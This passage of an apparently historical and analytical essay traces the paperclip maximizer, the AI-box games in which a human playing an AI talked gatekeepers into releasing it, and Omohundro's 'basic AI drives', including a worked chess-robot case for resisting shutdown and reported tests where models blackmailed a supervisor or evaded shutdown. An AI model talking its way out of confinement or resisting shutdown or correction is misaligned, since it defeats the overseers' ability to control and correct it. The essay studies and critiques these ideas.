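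An AI-assisted search of both archives also found no mention of paperclips before March 2003, but it was not thorough and could have missed some messages. Yudkowsky was discussing the example on SL4 on 15 February 2004, in a thread about ethics and physics. The message he was answering quotes an earlier one, evidently his own, about an AI turning "everything in sight into paperclips". The search missed these messages and dated the first SL4 discussion to June 2004, when subscribers already treated the example as familiar.

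In the February exchange, soon after the example's first appearances, Yudkowsky used it to argue that copies of an AI could learn different things in distant places without coming into conflict, as long as they all wanted the same thing. Another subscriber, Keith Henson, objected that an AI which thought about what paperclips are for might switch to plastic, then to report covers, and finally give up on holding paper together at all. Yudkowsky asked, "What does it matter so long as there are paperclips?" Henson was assuming that the machine would care about the human purpose of paperclips, but a machine that wants only paperclips could understand that purpose perfectly and have no reason to act on it.

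Yudkowsky's early views also give reason to doubt that a much earlier message exists. He took the danger lightly until about 2000, so he is unlikely to have been warning people about randomly chosen goals before then. A lost message would most likely date from between 2000 and early 2003, when archives of both lists survive, rather than from the large gap at the beginning of the Extropians archive, from 1991 to 1996.

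### From paperclips to squiggles

In 2018, Yudkowsky complained less about credit than about the lesson people drew from the paperclip maximizer. In the popular version, somebody puts an AI in charge of a paperclip factory and it turns the universe into paperclips. He told Harris that nobody at a serious laboratory would be foolish enough to give a powerful AI that goal. He worried that builders do not know how to give an AI any particular goal and make it last, so it might end up with a random one. Paperclips stood for something worthless even to a person with a very broad idea of what might be valuable.

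Researchers now call it an *outer alignment* failure when people give an AI the wrong goal, and an *inner alignment* failure when they train it towards a suitable goal but it learns a different one. Suppose a company wants an AI that keeps its customers satisfied. If it rewards the system for high survey scores and the system learns to falsify the surveys, outer alignment has failed, because the company rewarded the wrong thing. If the reward is right but the system learns to pursue some odd pattern that happened to go along with satisfied customers during training, inner alignment has failed. Yudkowsky says he meant this kind of odd pattern by a paperclip.

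To prevent the confusion, Yudkowsky came to prefer "squiggles" for the worthless molecular shapes, and LessWrong's wiki adopted the term. According to the revisions recorded in LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer*, the entry originally stated that Bostrom had first described the idea in 2003. An editor then renamed the machine a "squiggle maximizer" and traced it to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom "circa 2003". A later revision dropped Bostrom and credited Yudkowsky's message to the Extropians. Judging by the list of edits in the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, Raymond Arnold made both changes before 5 April 2023.

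None of this is independent evidence about 2003. The editor gave no source for the conversations. The note on the intended lesson originally presented it as fact, and the later revision attributed it to Yudkowsky, who "has since stated" it. The renaming was also incomplete, since LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* still describes the machine's conquest of space in a phrase from Bostrom's paper that mentions paperclip factories.

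Yudkowsky's older writing does not clearly support the new reading either. In the February 2004 message, he wrote that anyone who wanted something besides paperclips "should not build a paperclip optimization process", which sounds like advice to people who choose their machine's goal. His later reference entry, *Paperclip maximizer*, defines the machine as an agent that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. Its score is the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, so ten paperclips that last a hundred seconds count as much as a thousand that last one second. The definition leaves open how the agent got this goal.

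Yudkowsky's memory has some support from May 2003, two months after the paperclip message. He objected on SL4 that Hibbard's plan to train an AI on human happiness might produce vast numbers of microscopic mannequins. Much like squiggles, these are tiny, worthless objects that satisfy what a machine has learned but not what its makers wanted. It is impossible to tell from the March message whether he already had such cases in mind.

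Bostrom's version is less different than the wiki suggests. His programmers mean well but make a mistake in designing the goal system, so they did not intend to fill space with paperclip factories. He never described a factory owner who asks for too many paperclips. He does not specify the mistake, which could be a badly written goal or a failure to install a good one. A few lines later, he warns that people should be careful what they wish for from a superintelligence. This suggests that the goal was badly written, and most readers have understood the passage that way.

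### Borrowing, conversation or coincidence?

The dates suggest that Yudkowsky wrote about it first, and Bostrom could easily have seen the March message. He belonged to the Extropians list and knew Yudkowsky's work well enough to cite two of his web documents. But Bostrom may have finished the passage before 11 March, since the conference would have wanted the paper well ahead of July. He seems to have been working on his references in 2003, because the date he gave for *Creating Friendly AI* is most likely the year he consulted the web page, but he could have written the text either before or after Yudkowsky's message.

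Yudkowsky could equally have taken the image from Bostrom. He used it in March without explaining it, as he might have if he had already come across it in a draft or a conversation. But there is no record of such a draft, and he often wrote to the list this tersely.

The two men could have come up with the example independently, since a paperclip is an obvious choice for a cheap, harmless object that nobody would die for. But it would be quite a coincidence for two members of one mailing list to choose the same object, for the same kind of machine, within five months. The different lessons they drew are weak evidence of independent invention, though some people cite them as a sign of it. The difference depends mainly on what Yudkowsky said fifteen years later, and people who borrow an example often put it to a new use.

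The explanation that best fits the evidence is that Yudkowsky and Bostrom both got the image from conversation. That would explain why Yudkowsky felt no need to introduce it, why Bostrom credited nobody, and why Yudkowsky was unsure about its origin in 2018. The two men were discussing the same questions. In March 1999, in an Extropians thread called "Yudkowsky's AI (again)", a subscriber named Billy Brown doubted that a vastly powerful AI would care about anything as mundane as its supply of atoms. Bostrom replied "Why not?" and argued that if the AI were even slightly better off with people's atoms than without them, everyone could end up dead unless its builders had made sure that it was ethical. In September 2003, six weeks after his paper went online, Bostrom was the guest at an SL4 chat session.

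Even if Yudkowsky thought of the paperclip maximizer first, the 1999 message shows that Bostrom already had the argument behind his second paperclip passage, that a superintelligence could destroy people merely by using up what they are made of. Yudkowsky was then still inclined to trust a sufficiently intelligent machine. By the autumn of 2000, Minsky had supplied another part of the idea with his example of an AI that wipes out humanity so that it can work undisturbed on a mathematical problem. The paperclip example published in 2003 was a better illustration of a danger that several people had already described.

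### What would settle the matter

The most useful find would be a dated draft of Bostrom's paper, or the version he submitted to the conference. If a copy from before 11 March 2003 contained the paperclips, the paper's example would predate the one on the list. If an early draft made the same point with a different example, and the paperclips appeared only in a version from April or May, it would become much more likely that Bostrom borrowed them from the list.

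Finding the message Yudkowsky remembers would strengthen his claim to have been first. If it described molecular shapes and a random scoring rule, it would also confirm the lesson he says he intended. To show that Bostrom had read it, historians would also need a reply from him in the same thread, or private emails or chat logs in which the two discussed the example.

The list archives are now much easier to search than when people first looked into the question. In a comment on *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a LessWrong timeline of early ideas about AI, the maintainer of a new copy of the Extropians archive, covering 1996 to 2003, explained that settings on the old site had kept its messages out of Google. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* also links to a download of the complete data. A researcher could search it for machines that fill the universe with any trivial object,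 in case Yudkowsky's original message was about staples or thumbtacks instead of paperclips.

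## How did the "AI box" reach philosophy papers?

The idea of isolating an advanced AI is older than the name "AI box". Computer security already had a similar word, "confinement". In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how to stop a running program from passing information to any program except the one that started it. A tax program, for example, should give its results to the customer who runs it without sending a copy to the programmer.

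Lampson was not worried about what the program told its caller, since the program was supposed to give the caller results. Even a perfect solution to his problem would therefore not stop an advanced AI from talking its caller into releasing it.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, applied the word "confinement" to superhuman machines. He credited the proposal to Drexler, who had argued that rules or physical confinement would let people examine and use such a machine's results safely. Vinge called this "Drexlerian confinement" and thought it "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about half a minute of the masters' time. Within years, Vinge argued, the prisoner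 would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to bring freedom.

### Two bets in 2002

By 2002 the proposal was a regular topic on the mailing lists. In *AI-Box Experiments*, posted on 6 July, Yudkowsky (2002) gave the Extropians a short dialogue and asked whether it sounded familiar. One speaker suggests keeping an AI in "sealed hardware" until its makers are convinced it is safe. The other replies that an AI more intelligent than any human would convince them to let it out, however much security they put on "the box". The first speaker cannot imagine any words that would do this. The second offers to play the AI in a private chat of at least two hours, and to pay $10 if he fails.

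In this dialogue, the critic of the proposal is the one who calls it a box. Yudkowsky wrote both parts, so the dialogue is weak evidence of how other people talked, but the name does seem to have spread through the argument against the idea. The term "AI-Box" was certainly in use by July, because it appears in the title of that month's message. The message also links to posts in the March SL4 archive about the first game, so the term may be four months older.

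Other words were still in use. A subscriber named Colin Hales wrote of the AI's "jailer" and a "bottle", and Yudkowsky replied that some people would go on to argue for a larger "box", such as a sealed laboratory. By 9 July, Yudkowsky was calling supporters of the proposal "AI-boxers".

Yudkowsky had played the AI twice by then, against Nathan Russell in March and David McFadzean in July. Both men let the "AI" out, even though Yudkowsky had promised Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they refused. The second game ran to about four hours. The players had agreed on only two rules in advance, a minimum of two hours and secrecy about what they said.

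After the second game, Yudkowsky published fuller rules on a web page. The person playing the AI may not offer the gatekeeper anything of value in the real world, and wins only if the gatekeeper releases the AI deliberately. The gatekeeper can refuse for any reason or none, and can even drop out of character, but has to keep talking until the time is up. Yudkowsky said he had followed the AI player's rules in both games. He would play only against people who wanted to use a box and who said they could not imagine how even a superhuman AI would persuade them.

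This last condition reflects the belief he was trying to refute, that a gatekeeper who cannot imagine being persuaded to release the AI will keep it contained. If an ordinary person can persuade such a gatekeeper, that confidence is no protection against a far more capable AI. Michael Wiik, another subscriber, thought the exercise ridiculous and asked what would happen if the person playing the AI lied. Yudkowsky answered that the gatekeeper had to announce the release, so the AI's player could not cheat without the gatekeeper's consent.

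Hal Finney had a better objection. He was impressed, but he wondered how committed the two gatekeepers had been and what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds. He suggested that other people question the gatekeeper in public before the next game, so that everyone could see how firm the commitment was. Yudkowsky called this "a very interesting point" and added the suggestion to his web page. But public questioning can't make the game as serious as the real situation, because a gatekeeper in the game loses $10 or $20 by giving in, whereas the keeper of a real superintelligence might lose everything.

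### The secret transcripts and the later games

When a subscriber asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky refused. He did not want people to read them and decide that they would not have been convinced. He argued that people would find it harder to persuade themselves that it could not happen to them if they did not know what had happened to the gatekeeper. He also did not want anyone else to know "the human root password".

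This makes some sense. People who read a losing player's mistakes usually think they would have played better, and a published transcript would have invited replies to one conversation instead of the general point. But secrecy also made Finney's question impossible to answer. If Russell or McFadzean gave in for a reason that would not apply to a real AI, such as curiosity or boredom, nobody else could find out.

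Yudkowsky later played three more games, with stakes in the thousands of dollars. The first new gatekeeper, Carl Shulman, let him out, but the next two, Russell Wallace and D. Alex, did not. Yudkowsky then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

The record is too thin to show that Yudkowsky's persuasion worked only when little money was at stake, as some readers concluded, since he won one of the three expensive games. When he raised the stakes, he also stopped requiring gatekeepers to be sincerely convinced that even a superhuman AI would fail to persuade them. By his account, the later gatekeepers were mostly curious and did not seem to have that conviction, so the effects of the two changes cannot be separated.

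He therefore won three of five games in total, as he disclosed himself. But the web page that philosophers cited still lists only two games, both wins, because he never added the later ones.

### How Bostrom and Chalmers described the games

Anders Sandberg, a subscriber who later became Bostrom's co-author, joined the July debate and thought of trying the game on his role-playing group. Bostrom referred to the web page in his 2003 conference paper, about a year after the page went up.

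The term "AI box" appears in Bostrom's paper only in the reference list, in the title of the web page he cites. This is the first known academic appearance of the term and the first known citation of its source. In the text, Bostrom uses the words "fettered" and "confinement" when he suggests that a superintelligence might talk its way free. He then adds that there is "some preliminary experimental evidence that this would be the case". His vocabulary may come from Vinge, whose passage on the subject uses both "confinement" and "unfettered".

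"Experimental evidence" overstates what happened. Someone reading the phrase in a conference paper would picture a controlled study, possibly of software, but in fact two men each spent a few hours typing to a third. The sentence leaves out that a human played the AI. "Would be the case" is also stronger than the claim it supports, which is only that a superintelligence *might* get out this way.

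Yudkowsky himself was more modest, and warns on his web page that although he sometimes calls the AI box an experiment, the results are "strictly anecdotal evidence". Bostrom may never have seen this warning, because it could have been added later. The surviving copy of the page has a 2002 copyright date but also mentions MIRI, the Institute's name since 2013, so somebody has edited it.

The philosopher David Chalmers was more careful in *The Singularity* (2010), an article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. In note 21, he refers readers to Yudkowsky for "some experiments in 'AI-boxing'" and explains that humans play the AI and try to convince other humans to let them out. He does not call the games evidence or report who won. However, he attached the note to a very confident claim that a superintelligence in communication with us will leave its virtual world if it wants to. A reader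 could easily take the note as support for that claim.

Chalmers reasons that a superintelligence could learn enough about human psychology to work out what would get it released. This argument does not depend on the games, in which two mailing list subscribers lost a bet. His note about them would not persuade a reader who doubts the argument and is unnecessary for one who accepts it.

Both philosophers also cited Vinge's 1993 essay, but only for the singularity, the runaway growth of machine intelligence. For the argument about confinement, they cited Yudkowsky's web page, although Vinge had already made a similar case in his essay, which appeared in a NASA conference volume. The most likely reason is that Yudkowsky could report that people had tried out the scenario, while Vinge had only asked readers to imagine a prisoner.

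### What a reader could learn from the citation

Anyone who followed either reference would find the players' names, the dates, the stakes and the rules, with links to the SL4 messages reporting the results. They would not learn what anyone said, why the gatekeepers gave in or that there had been two defeats.

Ron Garret, a critic who commented on LessWrong, pointed out that the only evidence of a win was the gatekeeper's statement, so the two players could have conspired. A hoax seems unlikely, since a hoaxer probably wouldn't have announced his own losses. But Garret was right that outsiders had to rely on the players' word, and even an honest gatekeeper may not know exactly why he changed his mind.

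Two wins are also very little evidence of how often such persuasion works. If each gatekeeper had only a 22 per cent chance of giving in, two in a row would still do so about one time in twenty. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it assumes the players were a random sample, when they were volunteers from a small circle who already took superhuman AI seriously.

The games are better evidence against the claim that no human could talk a determined gatekeeper into opening the box, since a single honest counterexample is enough to refute it. The citation therefore gives some support to Bostrom's "might" and almost none to his "would". It also leaves open whether a gatekeeper would give in with real lives at risk, which the designer of an actual box would most want to know.

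Some people who found the games impressive were uneasy about citing them. Byzantine Laser started a discussion of them, *The AI Box Experiment*, on the forum of the role-playing game Eclipse Phase. One respondent, who wrote as an academic, knew some of those involved and vouched for their sincerity, but still wanted someone to run the experiment properly, without the secrecy, and ideally publish it in a peer-reviewed paper, so that academics could cite it "as anything but an anecdote".

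### Leakproofing and confinement

Chalmers used "AI-boxing" only for the role-playing games. He called the general idea the "leakproof singularity", an ideal in which people create AI, and then more intelligent AI, inside a simulated world that nothing can leak out of. He argued that this is "impossible, or at least pointless", because an AI is useful to people only if it affects them, and even observing the simulated world lets information out.

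The new name was partly justified because Chalmers's idea was broader. Yudkowsky's box held one machine with a channel to its programmers. Chalmers was thinking of a whole virtual world, and he was concerned about information about humans leaking in as well as AIs getting out. "Leakproof" covers leaks in both directions, including the inward leaks that "box" does not suggest.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, then took up Chalmers's question in the same journal. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) set out to formalise the problem "presented by David Chalmers" and began by defining what he called the "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem". The article has a 2011 copyright but came out in January 2012. That term, which is also the article's subtitle, reused Lampson's phrase 39 years after his note.

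"Confinement" suited such a paper because computer scientists already knew the word, and it had a definition that an author could extend to a new kind of program. "AI box" was associated with a game whose most important details were secret, which made it a poor starting point for a formal treatment. Chalmers had also given scholars a journal article to answer, and journals more often publish replies to articles than to web pages.

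The change of name also obscured the history. Someone who read only Yampolskiy's abstract would think the problem began with Chalmers, 17 years after Vinge argued against confinement and eight years after the games. Readers could still get to Yudkowsky through Chalmers's footnote, but they had to go through two articles.

The old name survived in the keywords. The publisher's record of the article (2012) lists "AI-Box" alongside "AI Confinement Problem" and "Leakproof Singularity". "AI-Box" is also the first keyword of another Yampolskiy paper, *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012), in a Springer volume on the philosophy of AI. He evidently expected some readers to search for the subject under its mailing-list name.

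## Where did the "basic AI drives" come from, and does the argument hold?

The term "basic AI drives" comes from talks and papers by Omohundro, a computer scientist, rather than from a mailing list, though many people from the mailing lists later used it. He had been working on machine learning since at least August 1987, when he gave a talk at Los Alamos on faster algorithms for neural networks, according to the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems. By 2007 the company was trying to build an AI that could understand its own behaviour and improve itself.

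On 9 September 2007 Omohundro spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference in San Francisco convened by the Singularity Institute. Bailey put the audience at about 600 (*Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, 2007), and Omohundro put it at about 1,000 (*The Singularity Summit 2007*, 2007). He told them that almost any goal gives rise to four "drives", towards efficiency, self-preservation, the acquisition of resources, and creativity (*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, 2007). He chose the word by analogy with human drives. An agent can go against a drive, but this puts it at a disadvantage, so it will do so only if its goals give it a reason.

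His *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007) followed on 24 October. On 30 November he posted a paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), whose title is the earliest known use of the full expression. He had ten minutes to present it on 3 March 2008, at a workshop in Memphis after AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence. The AGI-08 contents page lists it as one of nine workshop papers, separate from the 32 full-length papers. The bibliographic database DBLP gives its pages as 483 to 492.

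The term therefore went from coinage to first academic use within the same paper, in about three months. It then spread from print to the forums. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* and Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Basic AI drive*, both cite Omohundro's papers.

Omohundro was on the Singularity Institute's advisory board by October 2007, so his paper does not show an outsider independently taking up the circle's ideas. Parts of the argument had also appeared earlier, in the Institute's green-paint example of a machine that resists a new goal and in Bostrom's 1999 remark about people's atoms. Omohundro added a general reason to expect such behaviour from machines of almost any design.

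The printed version of the paper may lack some additions made to the online version, so it helps to check which one is being quoted. The version on Omohundro's website has a revision date of 25 January 2008. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of the workshop presentation, Omohundro (2009) mentions additions to the online version that followed comments from several people, particularly Carl Shulman (spelled "Schulman" in the transcript).

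### From any goal to the drives

In the workshop talk, Omohundro started with a system that pursues a goal by choosing the actions most likely to achieve it. He allowed any goal and any kind of system, such as a neural network or a theorem prover, as long as the system was powerful enough.

Such a system can change its own software or hardware. Improving itself is one of the most valuable actions it can take, because a faster algorithm helps with everything it does afterwards. Omohundro thought it hopeless to forbid self-improvement, because a system that could not change its own code might build another machine to run the improved version, or add a new layer of software and rewrite that instead.

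But bad changes also last. If a rewrite subtly alters the system's goal, everything the system does afterward may work against its original goal. It therefore has reason to study its own design before changing anything, and to state its goals explicitly so that later versions do not damage them by accident.

A system with several goals also has to weigh them against each other. A robot that plays chess and checkers must decide how many games of one are worth a game of the other. Economists represent such choices with a *utility function*, which gives every outcome a number. An action's *expected utility* is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A rational agent, in the economists' sense, picks the action with the highest expected utility.

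Omohundro needed to explain why machines would end up acting as if they were maximising expected utility, even if nobody designed them to. He drew on a body of theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern began in the 1940s. On his reading, an agent that does not act this way is open to exploitation, so it can lose resources and get nothing in return, even by its own standards.

The simplest case is a circular preference. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If it starts in New York, it will drive to Memphis, then to Chicago, and then back to New York. If each leg costs $100, the agent has spent $300 to end up where it started, and it will set off again.

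Inconsistent beliefs can be just as expensive. A gambler who gives a horse a 60 per cent chance of winning and a 60 per cent chance of losing will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the horse wins, and another 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it loses. Exactly one ticket pays, so he spends $1.20 to get $1.

Competition and natural selection remove such faults only when they cause trouble in practice. At the Summit, Omohundro recalled a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month, because evolution had not prepared it for shiny bumpers. A self-improving machine could search its own design for faults that nobody had exploited yet, and fix them whenever the repair didn't take too many resources. Omohundro concluded that such machines would come closer and closer to maximising expected utility.

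An agent of this kind will protect its utility function, because a future version with a different one would pursue different goals. Omohundro gave the example of a machine that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them.

Omohundro knew of three exceptions, which all arise because the machine has to store its utility function physically. First, the function can refer to itself. If it rewards the machine for time when the stored function equals zero, the machine does best by rewriting it. Second, the function may take up so much memory that the machine gains by deleting parts it never expects to use. Omohundro thought these two cases unlikely.

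He credited the third exception to Shulman and found it more interesting. In a conflict, a machine might add a desire for revenge to its utility function, even if revenge would leave it worse off, and then show the new function to its opponent. The opponent has good reason to believe the threat, so the machine may never need to carry it out. The mathematician Häggström, the economist James Miller and Yampolskiy later examined a similar situation in a 2020 paper on an AGI that modifies its utility function in a world with other agents.

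*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) added some less exotic cases. A machine facing destruction in a war might agree to new goals that kept part of its old ones, and a very poor machine might accept money to start promoting a company's products.

A machine can't achieve most goals if it stops running, so it has a reason to protect itself. More space, time, matter and usable energy help with almost any goal, so it also has a reason to acquire them, even if someone else has them now. Omohundro joked at the Summit that somebody might build a chess machine and find that it wanted to build a spaceship, because most resources are in space.

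### The chess robot in numbers

Omohundro's standard example was a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. Suppose, with invented figures, that it has won 50 games when its owner tries to unplug it. If it lets this happen, its total stays at 50. If it resists, it has a 20 per cent chance of staying on and winning another 1,000 games. The best choice depends on how its builders wrote the goal.

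| The robot's goal | Expected score if it accepts | Expected score if it resists | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win as many games as possible | 50 | 50 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 250 | Resist |
| Win 60 games, after which more wins count for nothing | 50 | 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 52 | Resist |
| Win 50 games, after which more wins count for nothing | 50 | 50 | Equal |
| Win as many games as possible, with a penalty of 300 for resisting | 50 | 250 − 300 = −50 | Accept |

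If the robot's goal is unlimited, it gains by resisting shutdown even when its chance of success is tiny, because accepting shutdown means no further wins. This is true even if it has no fear of death and was never told to survive.

A limited goal removes this incentive only once the robot has reached it. At 50 wins out of 50, resisting and accepting are equally good, so any downside to resisting makes accepting better. At 50 out of 60, the robot still gains by resisting, though only by two games instead of 200. A robot that has reached its target might still have a small reason to stay on if it isn't completely sure it counted correctly.

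The penalty works only if it is larger than the expected gain from resisting, which is the robot's chance of success multiplied by 1,000. A penalty of 300 is enough at a 20 per cent chance but fails once the chance rises above 30 per cent. The builders would therefore need to know how capable the robot would become. Omohundro was similarly cautious about goals with built-in limits on resources, because he expected that the pressure to acquire more would remain.

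Real chess programs don't behave this way. Responsible Intelligent Systems (2018), a project at Utrecht University, objected in *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* that a chess program's goals have no meaning outside the positions it searches. This is true, and Omohundro invited the objection by telling the workshop that his argument covered every system discussed at the conference, once it became powerful enough. But the robot in his example can predict what will happen in the real world if somebody unplugs it. The objection shows that his argument does not apply to programs that lack this ability, which include most software.

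In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled other critics standing up in his audiences, "red in the face", to shout that economics does not describe intelligence. Some accused him of treating machines like people, or said that the drives would appear only in creatures that had evolved. Neither complaint affects the chess example, which does not depend on emotions or evolution. Omohundro did accept that the drives would not apply to some "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, but he thought such goals were irrelevant to most real systems.

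### How likely are the drives to do harm?

The chess robot has nothing to lose by resisting, because it will play no more chess if it doesn't. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered AIs with more to lose. These AIs could get some of what they wanted by cooperating, and they might be able to defeat humanity but could not be confident of it.

Suppose victory is worth V to such an AI, defeat is worth D and cooperation is worth C. Fighting then has a higher expected utility than cooperating only if the AI's chance of winning is greater than (C − D) / (V − D). If victory is worth 100 and defeat 0, an AI that gets only 1 from cooperation should fight whenever its chance is above 1 per cent. If people can easily give it almost everything it wants, so that cooperation is worth 95, it should fight only if its chance is above 95 per cent.

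Shulman therefore suggested that if nobody could build a reliably safe AI, people might still reduce the risk by building systems whose demands would take few resources to satisfy, and by making credible commitments that would leave a dangerous AI with less to gain from aggression. His argument usefully corrects the picture of a machine that fights at any odds, but these measures offer little protection against an AI that is almost certain to win.

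Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, questioned whether the drives would appear. They thought that an AI of ordinary design almost certainly *could* develop them, but that concluding it very probably *would* required further assumptions.

Human behavior is one piece of evidence against the argument. Many people do not try to become more rational, and some turn down powerful careers. If an AI could have any motivation that a person can have, the argument needs a reason why AIs would usually be different. *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) also treats "the messy case of human motivations" as one of four possible weaknesses in the theory.

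Armstrong and colleagues also doubted that the threat of exploitation would turn every machine into a maximiser of expected utility. People buy overpriced extended warranties, but they seldom keep falling for the same trick until they have nothing left. A machine that lost equally little would have only a weak reason to redesign itself. It might also have a good reason not to, because a maximiser sacrifices anything missing from its utility function. A machine that did not fully understand its own values could lose some of them forever by committing to a utility function too early.

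This is the weakest step in Omohundro's argument. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is also sceptical that the threat of exploitation turns agents into maximisers. But the chess example doesn't depend on this step. A machine can resist shutdown without being perfectly rational, as long as it pursues a goal fairly consistently and understands that it can't do so while switched off. The objection does undermine Omohundro's claim that almost all advanced machines would end up with the same design and the same drives.

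Armstrong and colleagues concluded that Omohundro's predictions were much better as warnings of what could happen than as statements of what must happen. They also thought the theory could be useful as a simplified model, like supply and demand curves in economics. Designers could explain how their particular AI differed from the model and whether the difference made it safer.

By the 2020s philosophers were debating a broader version of the argument, in which AIs seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) reviewed it in *Artificial Intelligence* as one of two influential arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe.

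Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that defenders of instrumental convergence have not shown that most agents will pursue power, let alone pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. This does not follow even if power is useful for most goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people.

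Omohundro could agree. In his 2013 version, the robot becomes a killer because nothing in its utility function counts against murder. The disagreement is about how likely builders are to leave out something that important. Thorstad thinks it is less likely now that language models understand moral language so well. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused. But a chatbot's answer is weak evidence of what a more powerful system would do. A machine can also understand what people value without valuing it, as Yudkowsky pointed out about paperclips in 2004.

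### Theorems about power

Omohundro wanted a rigorous science of goal-driven systems, and in 2016 he praised a formal model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares as a great start. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best-known theorems in 2021, proving that under most ways of assigning rewards, agents in certain environments do best by keeping their options open.

In a small example, an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room and stay in whichever of two states it prefers. The three states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, in some order. In four of the six possible orders, the highest reward is in the room, so a far-sighted agent goes in. In the other two, it shuts down. If the room had nine states instead of two, shutdown would be best in only a tenth of the possible orders.

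Thorstad does not dispute the mathematics, but he doubts that it predicts how real agents will behave. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. Most possible rewards would then favour Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland hardly differs from being switched off, the number of states is a poor guide to its choice.

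He also objects that nobody assigns an agent's goals at random. There are many ways to harm an old lady who needs help crossing the street and only a few ways to help her, but this doesn't make a well-brought-up person likely to harm her. Similarly, training might make dangerous goals rare even if they greatly outnumber safe ones. This is a good reason not to read the theorem as a forecast. But the comparison assumes that training an AI works roughly as well as bringing up a person, and people who worry about AI doubt that it does.

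Tarsney defends more of the original idea. He considers agents that maximise expected utility and gives them random goals, to represent an observer's total ignorance of what they want. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful to most of them. But it is often impossible to say which of two options offers more power without knowing the agent's goals, so the result may not predict much. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since an agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about the one it likes best. Omohundro's argument is therefore most useful for the extremely capable machines he had in mind.

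Another dispute concerns shutdown. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argued that random desires would only bias agents towards some choices, not guarantee them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that self-preservation does not depend on such a bias. If a goal requires an agent to keep operating for some time, switching the agent off too early makes the goal harder to achieve by definition.

This is essentially the chess argument, and it is correct for any single goal of that kind. But Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes. Shutdown could then interfere with one goal and still be the best choice overall.

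Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six assumptions, an agent that expects to do better if nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. One assumption is that the agent does not care whether it has interfered with the button, apart from the consequences. Thorstad responds with the example of his dog, who picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog would rather eat it, but a request can change his preference. Similarly, a chess robot might value stopping highly when its owner asks and very little otherwise.

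### Experiments on language models

Since 2025, researchers have been able to look for the drives in working AI systems. In one test that Thorstad discusses, an Anthropic model learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and tried to blackmail him. In another, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. Some of the most capable models often found a way to keep working. Telling models to allow the shutdown made this much less common, though the effect varied by model. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind researchers found that clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in the models they tested.

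Thorstad argues that such results are weak evidence of what AIs would do when a catastrophe was at stake. He also notes that the models in the maths test had no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt their task. That is a fair criticism of people who see a will to live in these results, but Omohundro's argument does not require one. A model that avoids shutdown in order to finish its maths problems is behaving much like the chess robot. The results therefore support the claim that the drives *could* appear, though the success of clearer instructions suggests that the tendency was easy to override in these models.

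In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) examined how such tendencies change during training. They used OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small language model with public copies from different stages of its training. They gave each copy the same 76 tasks, on subjects such as evading shutdown, hacking computers and hiding unwanted behaviour, and had another AI judge whether the answers showed the kind of reasoning Omohundro predicted.

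After the model had learned from example answers, 19 of its 76 responses (25.0 per cent) showed such reasoning. The number rose to 29 after training on preferred and rejected answers. In the final stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for answers that a computer could check, such as solutions to maths problems. The number reached 35 (46.1 per cent) early in this stage but fell to nine (11.8 per cent) by the end. A larger version of the model also had a lower rate at the end of the final stage than after learning from examples.

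The rate should have kept rising if more training towards a goal always strengthened the drives, but it did not. However, resisting shutdown does not help a model solve a maths problem during training, so this kind of reward gives it little reason to learn to resist. The exact figures are also uncertain, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only about 69 per cent of the responses, and on 55 per cent at the peak. The test also measured what the model wrote, which may differ from what it would do. A more direct test of Omohundro's prediction would be to train a system on long tasks that a shutdown would interrupt, and see whether it learned to prevent shutdown.

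## What did the AGI conferences contribute?

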